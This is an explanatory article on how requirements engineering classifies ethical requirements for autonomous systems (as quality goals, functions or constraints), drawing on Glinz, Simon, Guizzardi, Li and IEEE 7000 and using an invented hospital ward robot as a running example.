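# Ethical requirements for autonomous systems as non-functional quality goals

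## How a quality differs from a function

Ethical requirements for autonomous systems are statements of how a machine that acts without step-by-step human control should treat the people around it. Typically, the machine must respect privacy, treat different people fairly, leave them room to choose, or let them see what it is doing and why. In requirements engineering, a part of software and systems engineering, engineers work out what people need from a system and write it down so that others can build and check the system. One school of requirements engineers classes ethical properties with reliability and ease of use. On this view, privacy is a property of the way a machine carries out all its tasks, and a machine can have more or less of it. Engineers usually call these properties non-functional requirements. They developed this vocabulary for ordinary software such as meeting schedulers,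 library catalogues and train controllers, before the interest in ethics arose.

### Requirements and the people who write them

*Glossary of Requirements Engineering Terminology* (Glinz, 2025) distinguishes three senses of "requirement": a need that a stakeholder perceives, a capability or property that a system must have, and the written record of either. A need may go unrecorded or be misstated in writing. A stakeholder is any person or organisation that influences the requirements or is affected by the system, so a patient affected by a hospital's robot is a stakeholder even if they neither bought it nor agreed to it. The requirements engineer works with stakeholders to draw out, document, validate and manage requirements. Glinz adds that this is usually "a role and not a job title", so a programmer or product manager may do the work without being called a requirements engineer.

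SEBoK's *System Requirements Definition*, an article in an online reference work for systems engineering, defines a requirement statement as an agreed obligation to "perform some function or possess some quality within specified constraints". Function, quality and constraint are easiest to tell apart on a single machine. The example here is an invented robot that watches over patients at night on a hospital ward and calls a nurse when one falls. Later sections return to it.

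"When a patient falls, the robot shall call the nurse on duty" is a functional requirement, something the system must do. "The robot shall respect the patients' privacy while it watches them" expresses a quality goal, a wanted property that the system can have to a greater or lesser degree. "The robot shall never send images outside the hospital" is a constraint, a limit that the system may not cross, whatever it would gain. Glinz describes a constraint as a requirement that narrows the space of solutions further than the functions and qualities alone would. Here, the constraint rules out sending encrypted pictures to a computer outside the hospital for analysis, even though that design might detect falls very well and protect privacy tolerably.

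In the same glossary, a non-functional requirement is a quality requirement or a constraint. Other authors draw the boundary elsewhere. When Glinz surveyed the definitions then in use in *On Non-Functional Requirements* (2007), the field had used the term for more than two decades without agreeing on its meaning. The disagreement becomes sharper when the requirement is an ethical one.

"Quality goal" also replaces an older word, "softgoal", which means a goal with no clear-cut criterion of success, but some quality goals do have such a criterion. In *Reasoning About Alternative Requirements Options*, Axel van Lamsweerde, a computer scientist at Louvain, gives the example of confidentiality. Engineers traditionally class "avoid disclosing sensitive information" as non-functional, yet he points out that one can always determine whether a disclosure has happened. Functions can also lack a clear-cut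 criterion. *Non-functional Requirements as Qualities, with a Spice of Ontology* (Li, Horkoff and colleagues, 2014) gives the example "Upon request, the system shall schedule a meeting", which leaves open what should happen on weekends or during power cuts. The ward robot's one function is similarly unclear, since nobody has yet said whether a patient who lowers herself to the floor to look for her slippers has fallen.

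### Why qualities are hard to pin down

A tester can check the robot's function by dropping a weighted dummy beside a bed and seeing whether the nurse's pager goes off. No comparable test exists for "respects privacy". Quality requirements unrelated to ethics can also be hard to test, as shown by four that Li and colleagues took from a public collection of real project documents. One required search results "in an acceptable time", which is too vague to measure. Another required that an administrator be able to activate a prepaid card within 5 seconds, but it was unclear whether 5.7 seconds would be acceptable. A third required a website to be available 24 hours a day, 365 days a year, which is impossible because of power failures and strikes. The fourth required an interface "appealing to callers and supervisors", but supervisors may disagree about what is appealing.

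Degree is the feature that sets a quality apart, and Li and colleagues give it a precise form. They treat a quality as a mapping, in the mathematical sense, from a subject to a value in some space of possible values. A requirement then says that the value must fall in a wanted region of that space, written

Q(SubjT) : QRG

where Q is the quality, SubjT the type of thing that has it, and QRG the region. The line abbreviates a universal claim: for every individual x of type SubjT, Q(x) lies within QRG. The vague search requirement becomes "processing time (file search): acceptable". By analogy, part of the robot's privacy goal might read "intrusiveness (bedside check): low". Li and colleagues tried their full language on 370 non-functional requirements from 15 projects and judged that it could handle them. That is evidence about ordinary software, gathered by the people who designed the notation.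 For an ethical quality the notation is useful mainly because it exposes what is missing. Processing time has a scale that everyone accepts, in seconds. Intrusiveness has none, so "low" names a region in a space that nobody has yet described.

Glinz observes that people broadly agree to measure performance by time, volume, and volume per unit of time, but that no such agreement exists for any other attribute. Asking stakeholders for a quality therefore also means getting them to agree on how to measure it.

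Non-functional requirements also often apply to the system as a whole rather than to individual features, as the textbook excerpt O'Reilly's *4.1 Functional and non-functional requirements* notes. A patient's privacy on the ward depends on where the camera points, how long the recordings last, who can read the alarm log, and how loudly the robot speaks at a bedside when five other patients can hear. A project manager therefore cannot assign privacy to one programmer as a component. However, Glinz mentions requirements, such as secure communication, that apply to only some uses of a system.

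Context also changes the value. When a robot draws back a bed curtain at three in the morning, the same arm movement is kind to a confused patient who has already fallen twice that week, but intrudes on one who is recovering well and asked to be left alone.

People in different positions may judge a quality differently. *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, a set of lecture slides by van Lamsweerde (2003), gives the example of a library where the staff want every book back within two weeks and the borrowers want to keep it as long as they need it. On a hospital ward, a daughter may want her father watched all night while he wants the camera off. Better measurement would not settle this, because they disagree about what good care at night is.

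### Satisficing

If a goal has no point at which it is fully met, engineers say that a design "satisfices" the goal when it meets it well enough. They took the word, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", from the American social scientist Herbert Simon. To satisfice is to settle for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one.

In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) recalls encountering the problem in the 1930s, during a field study of Milwaukee's recreation programme, which the school board and the public works department ran jointly. The heads of the two bodies appeared to agree on the programme's objectives, yet they quarrelled continually over how much money should go to playground maintenance and how much to play supervision. According to economics textbooks, they should have compared the return on the last dollar spent on each. They could not, because nobody had a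 measure of what a playground produces, and the two men pictured different things. One saw a green space in a grey city, and the other saw a place where children could play together with adult guidance.

Simon argued that people in that position use procedures that make an intractable decision tractable. One is satisficing, which means looking for satisfactory choices instead of optimal ones. Another is replacing abstract, global goals with tangible subgoals whose achievement can be observed and measured. Both have drawbacks. Satisficing can mean finding the true optimum of a simplified world or a decent answer in a more realistic one, and in Simon's view neither is generally better. Different subgoals can stand in for the same larger goal, and the choice among them depends on the decision maker's knowledge and surroundings and can also be shaped by self-interest.

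Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, trace satisficing to a 1955 paper and identify its two parts, an aspiration level and a search. The aspiration level is the minimum the chooser will accept, and the search continues until an option reaches it. Somebody looking for a house may set separate levels for price, floor size and location without combining them into one score. This makes the idea attractive for ethical qualities, since few people would say how much of a patient's privacy a given gain in safety is worth. But the chooser may also lower a level after a run of disappointing options. A hospital that satisfices on privacy may lower its standard each time a vendor fails to meet it. If the hospital regards any breach as unacceptable, it needs a constraint rather than a quality goal.

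The meaning of "satisficing" changed slightly when requirements engineering adopted the word. Simon's aspiration level is a threshold, and each option falls above or below it, but requirements engineering applies satisficing to goals that have no sharp threshold between met and unmet. Van Lamsweerde's 2001 survey, *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, explains it as achieving a goal "within acceptable limits, rather than absolutely". Such goals are therefore judged mostly by comparison. In one of van Lamsweerde's examples, the goal of a meeting scheduler is to "reduce the organiser's workload". One cannot strictly say whether the scheduler has achieved this, but one can say that it reduces the workload more than a rival design does.

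### Operationalisation

A project cannot rely on comparison alone, because programmers eventually need instructions and testers need numbers. Operationalisation replaces a general goal with design choices, measures or rules that people can build and check. Dalpiaz, Souza and Mylopoulos, in *The Many Faces of Operationalization in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, trace the practice to the physicist Percy Bridgman, who in 1927 called on scientists to define their concepts, however abstract, in measurable terms. Mass, for example, might be defined as the reading on a weighing scale or as resistance to force. Social scientists later did the same with less tangible concepts. A "free and fair judiciary" might be measured by counting government interferences in the courts and judges convicted of crimes.

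To specify a functional goal, an engineer names a function that a person or machine will perform, or records an assumption that the result will hold anyway, as when the designer of a meeting scheduler assumes that a room will always be free. A quality goal instead requires a measure. Dalpiaz and colleagues turn "low-cost scheduling" into a maximum of €20 per meeting and "good-quality meetings" into participation above 70 per cent. Li and colleagues turn an "acceptable" search time into at most 8 seconds.

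The number eight doesn't follow from the word "acceptable". Somebody chose it, and may have chosen badly. The judiciary measure has an obvious flaw, because a government whose judges already obey it has no need to interfere and would score very well. A limit on how many minutes per night the ward robot's camera runs would have a similar flaw, because the robot could stay well under the limit and still film a patient being washed.

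A quality goal can also guide a design without becoming a number or a function. Van Lamsweerde notes that engineers often use non-functional goals to select among alternatives. Suppose the robot's designers could detect falls with either a camera or pressure mats beside the beds. The privacy goal is a reason to choose the mats, even before anyone has worked out how to measure privacy.

### How goals entered requirements engineering

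Since at least the 1970s, writers on requirements had asked why a system is needed as well as what it should do. In the early 1990s two research groups made that question central. By van Lamsweerde's account, they had no contact with each other at the time. In Toronto, John Mylopoulos, Lawrence Chung and Brian Nixon published a framework in 1992 that represented non-functional requirements as soft goals, which have no clear-cut test of success. Chung, Nixon and Yu (1994) argued in *Using Quality Requirements to Systematically Develop Quality Software* that no systematic way of achieving such goals existed, and presented a method and a tool for pursuing them throughout development. Van Lamsweerde's own group built KAOS, short for "Keep All Objectives Satisfied", which concentrated on goals about behaviour that an engineer can verify formally. The Toronto group leaned towards satisficing, or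 meeting a goal well enough, while KAOS leaned towards satisfying it fully. Van Lamsweerde came to admire most the Toronto group's use of soft goals as criteria for choosing between designs, an idea that anyone who treats privacy or fairness as a quality goal is building on.

### What autonomy adds

Writers on goal-oriented requirements engineering use the word "agent" broadly. For van Lamsweerde, it covers any active component that can choose its behaviour, whether a person, a device or a program, and a goal usually needs several agents. Getting help to a fallen patient, for example, requires a robot to call and a nurse to come, and the software controls only the call. A system is autonomous in a stronger sense if it chooses among actions in situations that its designers did not list.

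That choice gives the requirements engineer more to specify. Vassev and Hinchey, of the Irish software research centre Lero, argue that requirements for autonomous and self-adaptive systems must also state which adaptations are possible, under what constraints, and how the system carries them out. Their method starts with the system's goals and derives supporting or alternative goals to pursue when something threatens the original ones. They applied it to BepiColombo, a European Space Agency mission to Mercury, where one objective was to place two spacecraft in their working orbits. The generic needs on their list, which include monitoring, robustness and resilience, concern a machine's ability to keep operating. That focus is reasonable enough for a space probe, because it carries no people whose privacy its manoeuvres could affect.

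Suppose a robot on a hospital ward finds a patient sitting on the floor at four in the morning, awake and apparently unhurt, who asks it not to fetch anyone. Its functional requirement is to call a nurse after a fall. It could call at once, over the patient's objection. It could first ask whether she is in pain, or explain that it has to call and then do so silently, or switch on the light and wake the whole room. All four options end with a nurse on the way, so the functional requirement alone cannot rank them. The designers could not have written a separate function for every such situation, because they did not know which ones would arise. A quality goal such as "respect the patient's choices" is general enough to apply to a case nobody foresaw, but therefore too general to determine which of the four options the robot should choose.

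## Deciding whether an ethical requirement is a quality, a function or a limit

An engineer who writes "the robot shall respect the patient's choices" into a specification has to classify that requirement, and the classification affects how her colleagues treat it. If she classifies it as a function, a tester will want a trigger and a response. If she classifies it as a quality goal, the designers will weigh it against cost and detection rates, and may accept less of it. If she classifies it as a constraint, they are not allowed to trade it off. Requirements engineers disagree about where ethical demands belong, and some doubt that "non-functional" was ever a sound category.

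### Ethicality as a quality like usability

Renata Guizzardi, Glenda Amaral, Giancarlo Guizzardi and John Mylopoulos have made the fullest case for treating ethics as a quality. In *An ontology-based approach to engineering ethicality requirements* (2023), they use the term "ethicality requirements" by analogy with usability, reliability and portability requirements. "Ethical requirements" could suggest that the requirements themselves are ethical, whereas they mean that the system should be ethical.

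The analogy also has a substantive basis, because considerateness, like usability, shows in everything a robot does, from how it enters a room to how long it stays. Designers who treat ethics as a quality can use engineers' existing methods for eliciting, comparing and trading off qualities.

The group's own method is Ontology-based Requirements Engineering. In computing, an ontology is an explicit account of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. *Trustworthiness Requirements* (Amaral, Guizzardi and colleagues, 2021) had already proposed the method for requirements about trust. *Ontology-Based Requirements Engineering* (Guizzardi and Guizzardi, 2024) summarises how it works for ethics. The researchers first analyse ethicality requirements as non-functional requirements and record the concepts involved. They then add instances of those concepts, which gives them guidelines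 for questioning stakeholders. The analyst can write up the answers in any form she prefers, such as a table, user stories or a goal model.

Most of the work lies in replacing broad principles with narrower concepts. Guizzardi and Guizzardi take four principles from a framework for AI ethics that the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues published in 2018:

- Beneficence, or doing good, becomes the creation of "gain events", which affect a stakeholder's intentions positively.
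- Non-maleficence, or doing no harm, becomes the prevention of "loss events", which affect those intentions negatively.
- Autonomy becomes a matter of delegation. A person hands some decisions to the system and keeps others, and the requirements state the duties, permissions and powers that result.
- Explicability becomes a record of each decision: the options available, the one the system chose, and the criteria it applied.

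For example, a patient sitting on the floor at four in the morning might ask the ward robot not to fetch anyone. An analyst using this method would ask which decisions the patient has handed over to the robot and which she has kept. An explicability requirement would have the robot record the ways it could have called a nurse, which one it chose, and whether it chose that one for speed or for quiet.

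These definitions make ethics easier to work with, but on their own they do not settle whose intention counts for more when two people's intentions conflict. For example, a patient with a weak hip may intend to walk to the bathroom alone. If the robot talks her out of it, that is a loss event for her and a gain event for her surgeon. The analysis also omits justice, the remaining principle in Floridi's framework, so it does not yet cover fairness between patients.

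The evidence for the method is thin. In 2023 the group compared its requirements for a driverless car with those from a similar case, and checked how well the method covered the European Union's guidelines for trustworthy AI. A year later Guizzardi and Guizzardi still hoped to apply it to real cases. *Towards Ethics-Driven Requirements Engineering* (2025), a proposal to extend the framework for autonomous vehicles, also notes that little experience has been documented and that empirical studies are lacking.

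### Why a value may be more than a goal

Other researchers accept that methods for quality goals can handle moral values but deny that values are quality goals. Detweiler (2016), in *Accounting for Values in Design*, reprints this argument from a 2011 paper with Koen Hindriks and Catholijn Jonker. One of their examples is Facebook, which in 2009 stopped letting users choose who could see their lists of friends, and made profile pictures and liked pages public. Users objected that this violated their privacy, and the company replied that it was upholding openness. Detweiler and his co-authors take the episode to show that designers put their own values into software, often without noticing until the software is in use.

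Detweiler and his co-authors base their main argument on what a value is. Following Maria Miceli and Cristiano Castelfranchi, they describe a value as a judgement that something is good. Such a judgement gives rise to norms, because whoever thinks honesty is good also thinks that people ought to be honest. A quality goal does not give rise to such norms. Engineers may satisfice it and do nothing morally wrong merely by falling short of it, whereas someone who violates a value does wrong. They also point out that maintainability and portability concern the system, while autonomy, trust and justice concern people and society.

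They proposed six principles for any design method to handle values properly. Its users should elicit the relevant values of everyone involved, including the designers, and address them in every phase. They should state at each stage what a value means for the system, and use that value to justify design decisions. They should take conflicts between values to the stakeholders. If the designers' values conflict with the stakeholders', the designers should also raise this with whoever ordered the system.

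The team then tested Tropos, a method for building software out of interacting agents, against these principles. They used the example of a conference management system, which researchers use to submit papers and review one another's work. In interviews, authors complained that anonymous reviewing kept them from judging a reviewer's expertise and let reviewers push their pet topics. Reviewers said anonymity let them be as critical as they needed to be. The interviewers traced the authors' complaint to transparency and accountability, and the reviewers' preference to privacy and the quality of publications.

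Tropos could represent values only as quality goals, so the team modeled them that way. With this approach, the method satisfied the principles on addressing values in every phase and stating them explicitly, and partly satisfied three more. It failed the principle on conflicts between designers and stakeholders because its models do not include designers. The notation also had no direct way to state that transparency and privacy conflict. The team concluded that Tropos needed a separate symbol for values, with links to the people who hold them and to the goals and norms that follow from them.

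A better notation could fix the missing designers and missing arrows. The claim about moral wrongness is more fundamental, but it proves less than it may seem to. Leaking medical records is wrong, yet engineers have long treated security as a quality without concluding that leaks are forgivable. It helps to distinguish who holds a value from what has a quality. The patient values privacy, which means thinking it good and expecting others to respect it, while intrusiveness is a quality that the robot can have more or less of. The value is the reason for the requirement, and the quality is what the requirement is about. Detweiler's separate symbol for values fits this distinction quite well.

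Volkswagen's diesel cars illustrate the remaining worry about satisficing. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that recognised an official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. On the road, some cars emitted almost 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The cars would still have met a quality requirement for low emissions if the official test was the measure. The international standard that Li and colleagues use as their reference lists eight product qualities, including reliability, security and portability, but not honesty. Adding honesty would not obviously help, because an engineer who satisficed it would be deciding how much deception of the regulator was tolerable.

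### Both at once, or beyond any trade

*Transparency and Explainability of AI Systems* quotes an earlier definition by Guizzardi and colleagues, under which a requirement for an AI system is ethical if it derives from an ethical principle or code. This definition depends on a requirement's origin and does not specify its type, so the paper treats ethical requirements as a mixed group that includes both functions and qualities.

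Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, model what they call normative requirements both as definite goals that the system must satisfy and as qualitative concerns such as privacy, autonomy or discomfort. In their body-sensor study, for instance, respect for autonomy leads to a rule that the system may monitor only the vital signs a patient has authorised. This approach preserves both meanings of "respect autonomy", but a project manager still has to work out which part of the requirement to test and which part should guide the choice between designs.

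In *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) offer a more practical division, based on a review of 159 studies that proposed concrete solutions for responsible AI. They sort seven common principles by how engineers can handle them. They treat privacy, safety and security, fairness, and human values as software qualities, because engineers can pursue and check them much as they do other qualities, some by measurement and others through established design patterns. They treat transparency, human control and accountability as functions. The system needs one function to deliver an explanation, another to let people challenge its output, and a third to trace who was responsible for what.

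This grouping conflicts with the ontology-based analysis, which treats explicability as a quality. *Transparency and Explainability of AI Systems* also calls explainability an emerging quality requirement. The conflict shrinks because the two sides are classifying different things. Displaying reasons on a screen is a function, and a tester can confirm that the screen appears. A frightened passenger can understand those reasons to varying degrees, which is a quality. Lu and colleagues have classified the display, which an engineer would build first. Their scheme also splits autonomy, placing respect for people's autonomy under human values, a quality, and the power to challenge the system under human control, a function.

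A different objection is that some ethical requirements are limits. Designers may trade a quality goal for other benefits, but some ways of treating people should be ruled out whatever the benefit. Suppose that filming patients while nurses wash them would raise the ward robot's detection rate from 90 to 99 per cent. The hospital would have to weigh this gain against privacy if privacy were only a quality goal, but not if it had already ruled out such filming. Silva Junior and colleagues make this distinction using Floridi's terms "hard ethics" and "soft ethics". Hard ethics consists of constraints that no negotiation can change, such as those on safety and certification. Soft ethics covers values such as autonomy, privacy and fairness, which leave room for interpretation and controlled trade-offs.

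Whole values are hard to sort this way. Silva Junior and colleagues put privacy and autonomy on the soft side, yet their study lists healthcare and data-protection regulations as a source for its consent goal. Privacy therefore includes both limits and softer requirements, since some uses of a patient's data are forbidden outright and others are open to judgement. Each limit also rules out designs that might have served patients well, and two together can leave the robot with no permissible action. For example, a robot that must not leave a fallen patient without help or summon anyone against her will cannot comply with both limits if she refuses help.

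### Doubts about the category itself

All of these positions assume that engineers can tell a quality from a function. Glinz showed in 2007 that rewording a requirement can easily move it from one class to the other, even when the underlying concern is the same. "The system shall prevent any unauthorized access to the customer data" is non-functional by every definition in his survey. It stays non-functional if an engineer makes it precise by requiring that the probability of an intruder's success be below 10⁻⁵. But if she writes that the database shall grant access only to users who have identified themselves by name and password, the requirement is functional.

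Glinz had earlier tried abandoning the terms "functional" and "non-functional", but found this too radical for practical work. His 2007 solution was to classify a requirement by the concern behind it, using four questions in a fixed order. A requirement is functional if somebody stated it to specify the system's behaviour, data or reactions to input. Otherwise, it is a performance requirement if the concern was timing, speed, volume or throughput, and a quality requirement if the concern was some other specific quality. Any remaining restriction is a constraint.

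Under this scheme, a rule that the ward robot must knock before entering could be a quality requirement if somebody wrote it out of concern for privacy. Rewording a requirement no longer changes its class, but the engineer must know why somebody wrote it, and old specifications often do not record that. Two engineers might also disagree at the first question, since knocking is plainly behaviour.

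*Are "Non-functional" Requirements really Non-functional?* (Eckhardt, Vogelsang and Méndez Fernández, 2016) examines 346 requirements that were labelled non-functional, or labelled with the name of a quality, in 11 industrial specifications from fields such as finance and railways. Dropping some and splitting others that contained several demands gave 530 requirements. Of these, 74.7 per cent described what the system does, either at its interface or internally. The rest described how it is built or represented, such as the platform it must run on. Ordinary functions labelled as something else made up 22.1 per cent of the total. Since companies usually test non-functional requirements less thoroughly, Eckhardt et al. warn that about one requirement in five was not properly analysed because of its label.

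That warning matters for ethics because a hospital would not want "call a nurse if the patient says she is in pain" to go untested just because it appears in a chapter headed "Ethics". The 74.7 per cent figure is still compatible with qualities being real, since Eckhardt and colleagues count "the system must react on every input within 10ms" as behaviour even though speed of reaction is a matter of degree. The finding is mainly evidence against the assumption that qualities cannot be tested. Their classification is also somewhat fragile. In a pilot, independent raters agreed so seldom that the team judged its categories unclear, and for the main study two of the researchers classified the requirements together using a decision tree. The quality standard they used has no heading for fairness or respect, so the study is only indirect evidence about ethical requirements.

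Li and colleagues did a similar re-sorting of their 370 requirements, with a category for mixtures:

| What the "non-functional" requirement turned out to be | Number |
|---|---|
| A quality alone | 187 |
| A function or a constraint on a function, combined with a quality | 61 |
| A function | 52 |
| A constraint on a function | 50 |
| A function combined with a constraint on it | 12 |
| An assumption about the surroundings | 8 |

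The 66 security requirements are the most instructive for ethics because many govern who may do what to whom. Only two were pure qualities, 14 were functions, and 32 were constraints on functions, typically of the form "only users with this role may perform this action". Li and colleagues judged that all 32 constraints and 11 of the 14 functions contributed to a quality. A requirement written as a function or a constraint can therefore still serve a quality.

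To their notation for quality requirements, with its wanted region of values, Li and colleagues add three operators for relaxing a requirement that nobody could meet in full. The operator U, for universality, states in what share of cases the requirement must hold. G, for gradability, states how nearly it must hold in each case. A, for agreement, states what share of observers must agree that it holds. One part of the ward robot's privacy goal would then look like this:

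QG := intrusiveness (bedside check): low

U(QG): 95%

G(QG): nearly

A(QG): 80% of the patients

The second line requires 95 per cent of bedside checks to have low intrusiveness. The third accepts a check whose intrusiveness is close to low, and the last requires four patients in five to agree that the checks are unintrusive. Engineers can also combine the operators, for example by requiring 95 per cent of the checks to be nearly unintrusive.

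This is a sensible way to replace "always" with something achievable for a website, but for an ethical quality the percentages don't show who bears the failures. If the intrusive 5 per cent of checks are spread evenly over the ward, each patient has an occasional bad night, but if they all fall on one man with dementia who cannot complain, the robot meets the same requirement while treating him badly every night. The agreement operator has the same defect, because the fifth of patients who object may be the ones with the most to lose. An engineer who notices the problem can fix it by applying U to each patient separately.

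The operators also clarify what a limit is. Because faults happen, no engineer can guarantee that an image will never leave the hospital, and the guarantee may have to be stated as a probability, as in Glinz's example of the intruder. The prohibition is still a limit rather than a quality goal, because the hospital tolerates a small risk of accidental failure but does not allow the designers to send a few images on purpose in exchange for better fall detection.

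### Sorting a driverless car's requirements

Guizzardi and Guizzardi classify ethicality as a quality and illustrate their four principles with eight requirements for a driverless car. Those requirements are a fair test of that claim. The table sorts them by their wording alone.

| Requirement for the car | Principle | Kind, as worded |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the quicker route | Beneficence | Function with a performance measure |
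| Stop before a crosswalk whenever a pedestrian is waiting | Beneficence | Function |
| Keep enough distance while overtaking | Non-maleficence | Quality |
| Drive defensively | Non-maleficence | Quality |
| Follow traffic laws | Autonomy | Limit |
| Do not change destination unless the passenger explicitly asks | Autonomy | Limit |
| Explain why it does or does not overtake | Explicability | Function |
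| Explain why it chose a route | Explicability | Function |

Only two of the eight read as qualities. "Enough distance" refers to a measurable property without specifying the range of values wanted, just as "acceptable" did for search time. "Defensively" describes how the car should drive at all times. The crosswalk rule has a trigger and a response, and a tester could check it with a dummy at the kerb. The rule about the destination is a prohibition, which the car either obeys or breaks.

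One could argue that if six of the eight examples are functions or limits, "non-functional" is the wrong name for the class, and using it invites the neglect that Eckhardt and colleagues describe. The first example, choosing the quicker route, raises a further doubt because any satnav does this. It counts as ethical here only because it helps the passenger do what she intends, and by that standard nearly every useful feature of a car would be an ethical requirement.

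Guizzardi and Guizzardi could reply that the six are qualities that somebody has already operationalised, as a password rule operationalises security. The crosswalk rule would then operationalise something like consideration for pedestrians, and the destination rule would operationalise respect for the passenger's choices. Guizzardi and Guizzardi describe their analysis as turning principles into more concrete concepts, so its results should be concrete.

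This reply is a little too easy, because one can invent a quality behind any function. Calling a nurse could operationalise "helpfulness", and printing an invoice could operationalise "candour about money". A reasonable check is whether the supposed quality requires anything more once the car obeys the rule.

A car could stop at every crosswalk, as the rule requires, and still be inconsiderate if it stopped a hand's breadth from the pedestrian's shins and crept forward while she crossed. It could explain its route with a list of 400 numerical weights that hardly anyone but an engineer would understand. It could also obey the rule against changing course without an explicit request, yet suggest a different restaurant every two minutes until the passenger gave in. In all three cases, the quality separates good designs from bad ones that the rule allows, so there is good reason to keep both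 in the specification.

The destination rule nevertheless differs from the other two. Suppose one design is courteous on every journey but once a year takes a passenger somewhere she did not ask to go, because its designers judged that she would like it there. Its average score for respecting choices might be excellent, but she would still have a valid complaint, however high the average. Viewing ethicality as a quality therefore explains fairly well where such requirements come from and what their rules leave out, but engineers would be wrong to infer from it that every ethical requirement can be satisficed.

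### A short test

An engineer can ask whether each ethical requirement can be met to different degrees, whether the designers may trade some of it for something else, and whether it applies to one action or to how the system performs all its actions.

To test whether a requirement can be met to different degrees, an analyst can imagine two designs that both satisfy it as written and ask whether one could still satisfy it better. Two robots that both call a nurse within ten seconds of a fall meet that requirement equally well, but two that both "respect privacy" may differ a great deal in how well they do so.

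Li and colleagues offer useful wording for the question about trading. When a stakeholder demands something in every case, they advise engineers to ask, "Could you live with less, and if so, how much less?" They meant the question as a way to relax unrealistic requirements, but it can also help identify limits. If the stakeholder answers with a firm "no" and would refuse any exchange, whatever the gain, the requirement is a limit, even if it can be met to different degrees.

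By asking what a requirement attaches to, an engineer can find statements that are not yet requirements on the system. Hoang and Kolp, in *Goal, Soft-goal and Quality Requirement* (2010), point out that "happy customer" has no clear-cut criterion but is still not a quality of the software, because it describes someone outside it. Security is a quality, but it has to be a quality of something, such as a banking transaction. "Patients feel respected" has the same problem as "happy customer". The engineer first has to work out which of the robot's actions make patients feel respected, and only then can she ask how respectfully it performs them. Hoang and Kolp also observe that some requirements look non-functional at first but turn out to be functional once they are detailed, so she may have to repeat the test as the specification grows.

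A requirement is a quality goal if it can be met to a greater or lesser degree, designers may trade it off, and it concerns how the system does everything it does. A requirement that applies to a single action and is either met or unmet is a limit if nobody may trade it off, and a function otherwise. Many ethical demands will only partly fit any one category, and the engineer should then split them. For the ward robot, "respect privacy" might become a limit, "never film a patient being washed", a quality goal, "otherwise observe as little as the task allows", and a function, such as switching the camera off when a nurse draws the curtain.

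Nobody has tested these questions with independent raters, but Eckhardt's pilot suggests that they would sometimes disagree. The question about trading will probably cause most of the disagreement, because the answer depends on whom the engineer asks. When the patient on the floor wants nobody fetched, a hospital lawyer might treat a competent adult's refusal of help as a limit on what the robot may do. The night nurse might see it as one consideration among several, and the patient's daughter might give it no weight. The engineer cannot classify the requirement until the hospital decides how to treat such a refusal, and patients should have a say in that decision.

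## Finding the ethical qualities a system should have

Engineers have to identify an ethical requirement before they can classify it, and the quickest source is a published list of values. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, count more than 80 institutions, including the European Commission and the OECD, that have issued such lists for digital systems, mostly for AI. The five most widely accepted values on these lists are transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy.

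They advise against starting from such a list, because it steers what people notice. Students in Vienna analysed an indoor tracking system for a fashion shop with elderly customers. One group had read a list that included privacy, and named privacy as the main ethical challenge. Another group skipped the list, talked to customers in the shop, and named helpfulness instead. The customers wanted a sales assistant quickly and minded sharing their location less if it got them one. Because the groups differed in both the list and the visit, the comparison cannot show which one mattered. Privacy law also applies to the customers' location data whatever they think about sharing it, so a list is still useful later as a check.

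### From an idea for a system to a list of values

Information systems researchers Sarah Spiekermann and Till Winkler call their alternative Value-based Engineering. A team first looks for the values at stake in one particular system and setting, then compares them with laws and existing lists. The method developed alongside IEEE 7000, a voluntary standard from the engineers' association IEEE, and Spiekermann was vice-chair of the standard's working group. IEEE approved the standard in June 2021 and lists it as active (IEEE, 2021). ISO and IEC adopted it in November 2022. The adopted version has five processes: exploring the concept of operations and its context, eliciting and ranking values, defining ethical requirements, risk-based design, and managing transparency, which includes keeping the records (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022). The standard doesn't specify which values to choose, so a company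 can comply with it and still choose poor ones.

*Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020) illustrates the steps with a telemedicine start-up called TM. The work begins with a concept of operation, a rough account of the system's parts, users, data flows and links to other systems. TM's patients would speak by video to a general practitioner, who would give a first diagnosis, write prescriptions and sick notes, and refer them to a specialist other doctors rated highly. TM planned to rent its video software and cloud storage. If the cloud company lost the health records, patients would blame TM, so the method includes such partners in the ethical analysis.

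The team also describes where and how people will use the system, because a rule that looks harmless in the laboratory can be terrible in a setting nobody described. Spiekermann and Winkler give the example of a household robot programmed always to tell the truth, in a home that is hiding a political dissident. When the regime's police come to the door, the robot gives him away. TM's description raised an ethical question before anyone had asked about values. Specialists might expect their ratings to stay confidential and not be used commercially, while the company was thinking of making money from them.

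The next step is to list the stakeholders. Direct stakeholders use or buy the system, and indirect stakeholders are affected by it without using it. The distinction comes from value sensitive design, an older research tradition that aims to build human values into technology. TM's list had 20 entries. The direct stakeholders included students who might want a sick note on exam day, and uninsured members of foreign minorities who did not speak the national language. Young doctors without a reputation, who would get no good ratings, were indirect stakeholders. The article also counts elderly people without internet access as direct stakeholders, although they could not use a video service. Including them matters more than how they are classified, because an ordinary usability test would never recruit them.

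Representatives of these groups then answer three questions, each drawn from an ethical theory:

- Utilitarianism: what good and bad consequences would follow if many people used the system?
- Virtue ethics: what would long-term use do to the character of the people affected?
- Duty ethics: which of the values at stake are so important that you would want society to preserve them?

For the ward robot, asking the first question would quickly identify faster help after falls and worse sleep. Asking the second might identify a risk that a hospital's purchasing department would miss: nurses who rely on the robot may stop looking in on patients who have not fallen.

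TM's business plan had named 12 values, such as efficiency, convenience and flexibility. The three questions produced 214 possible negative effects on values and 253 positive ones. The utilitarian question produced the most ideas, and the virtue question the most original ones about character and relationships. For instance, rating one another might make doctors competitive, greedy and dishonest, and patients might lie to a doctor on a screen to get a sick note. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy*, a 2022 study, likewise concludes that different theories encourage different perspectives on a technology.

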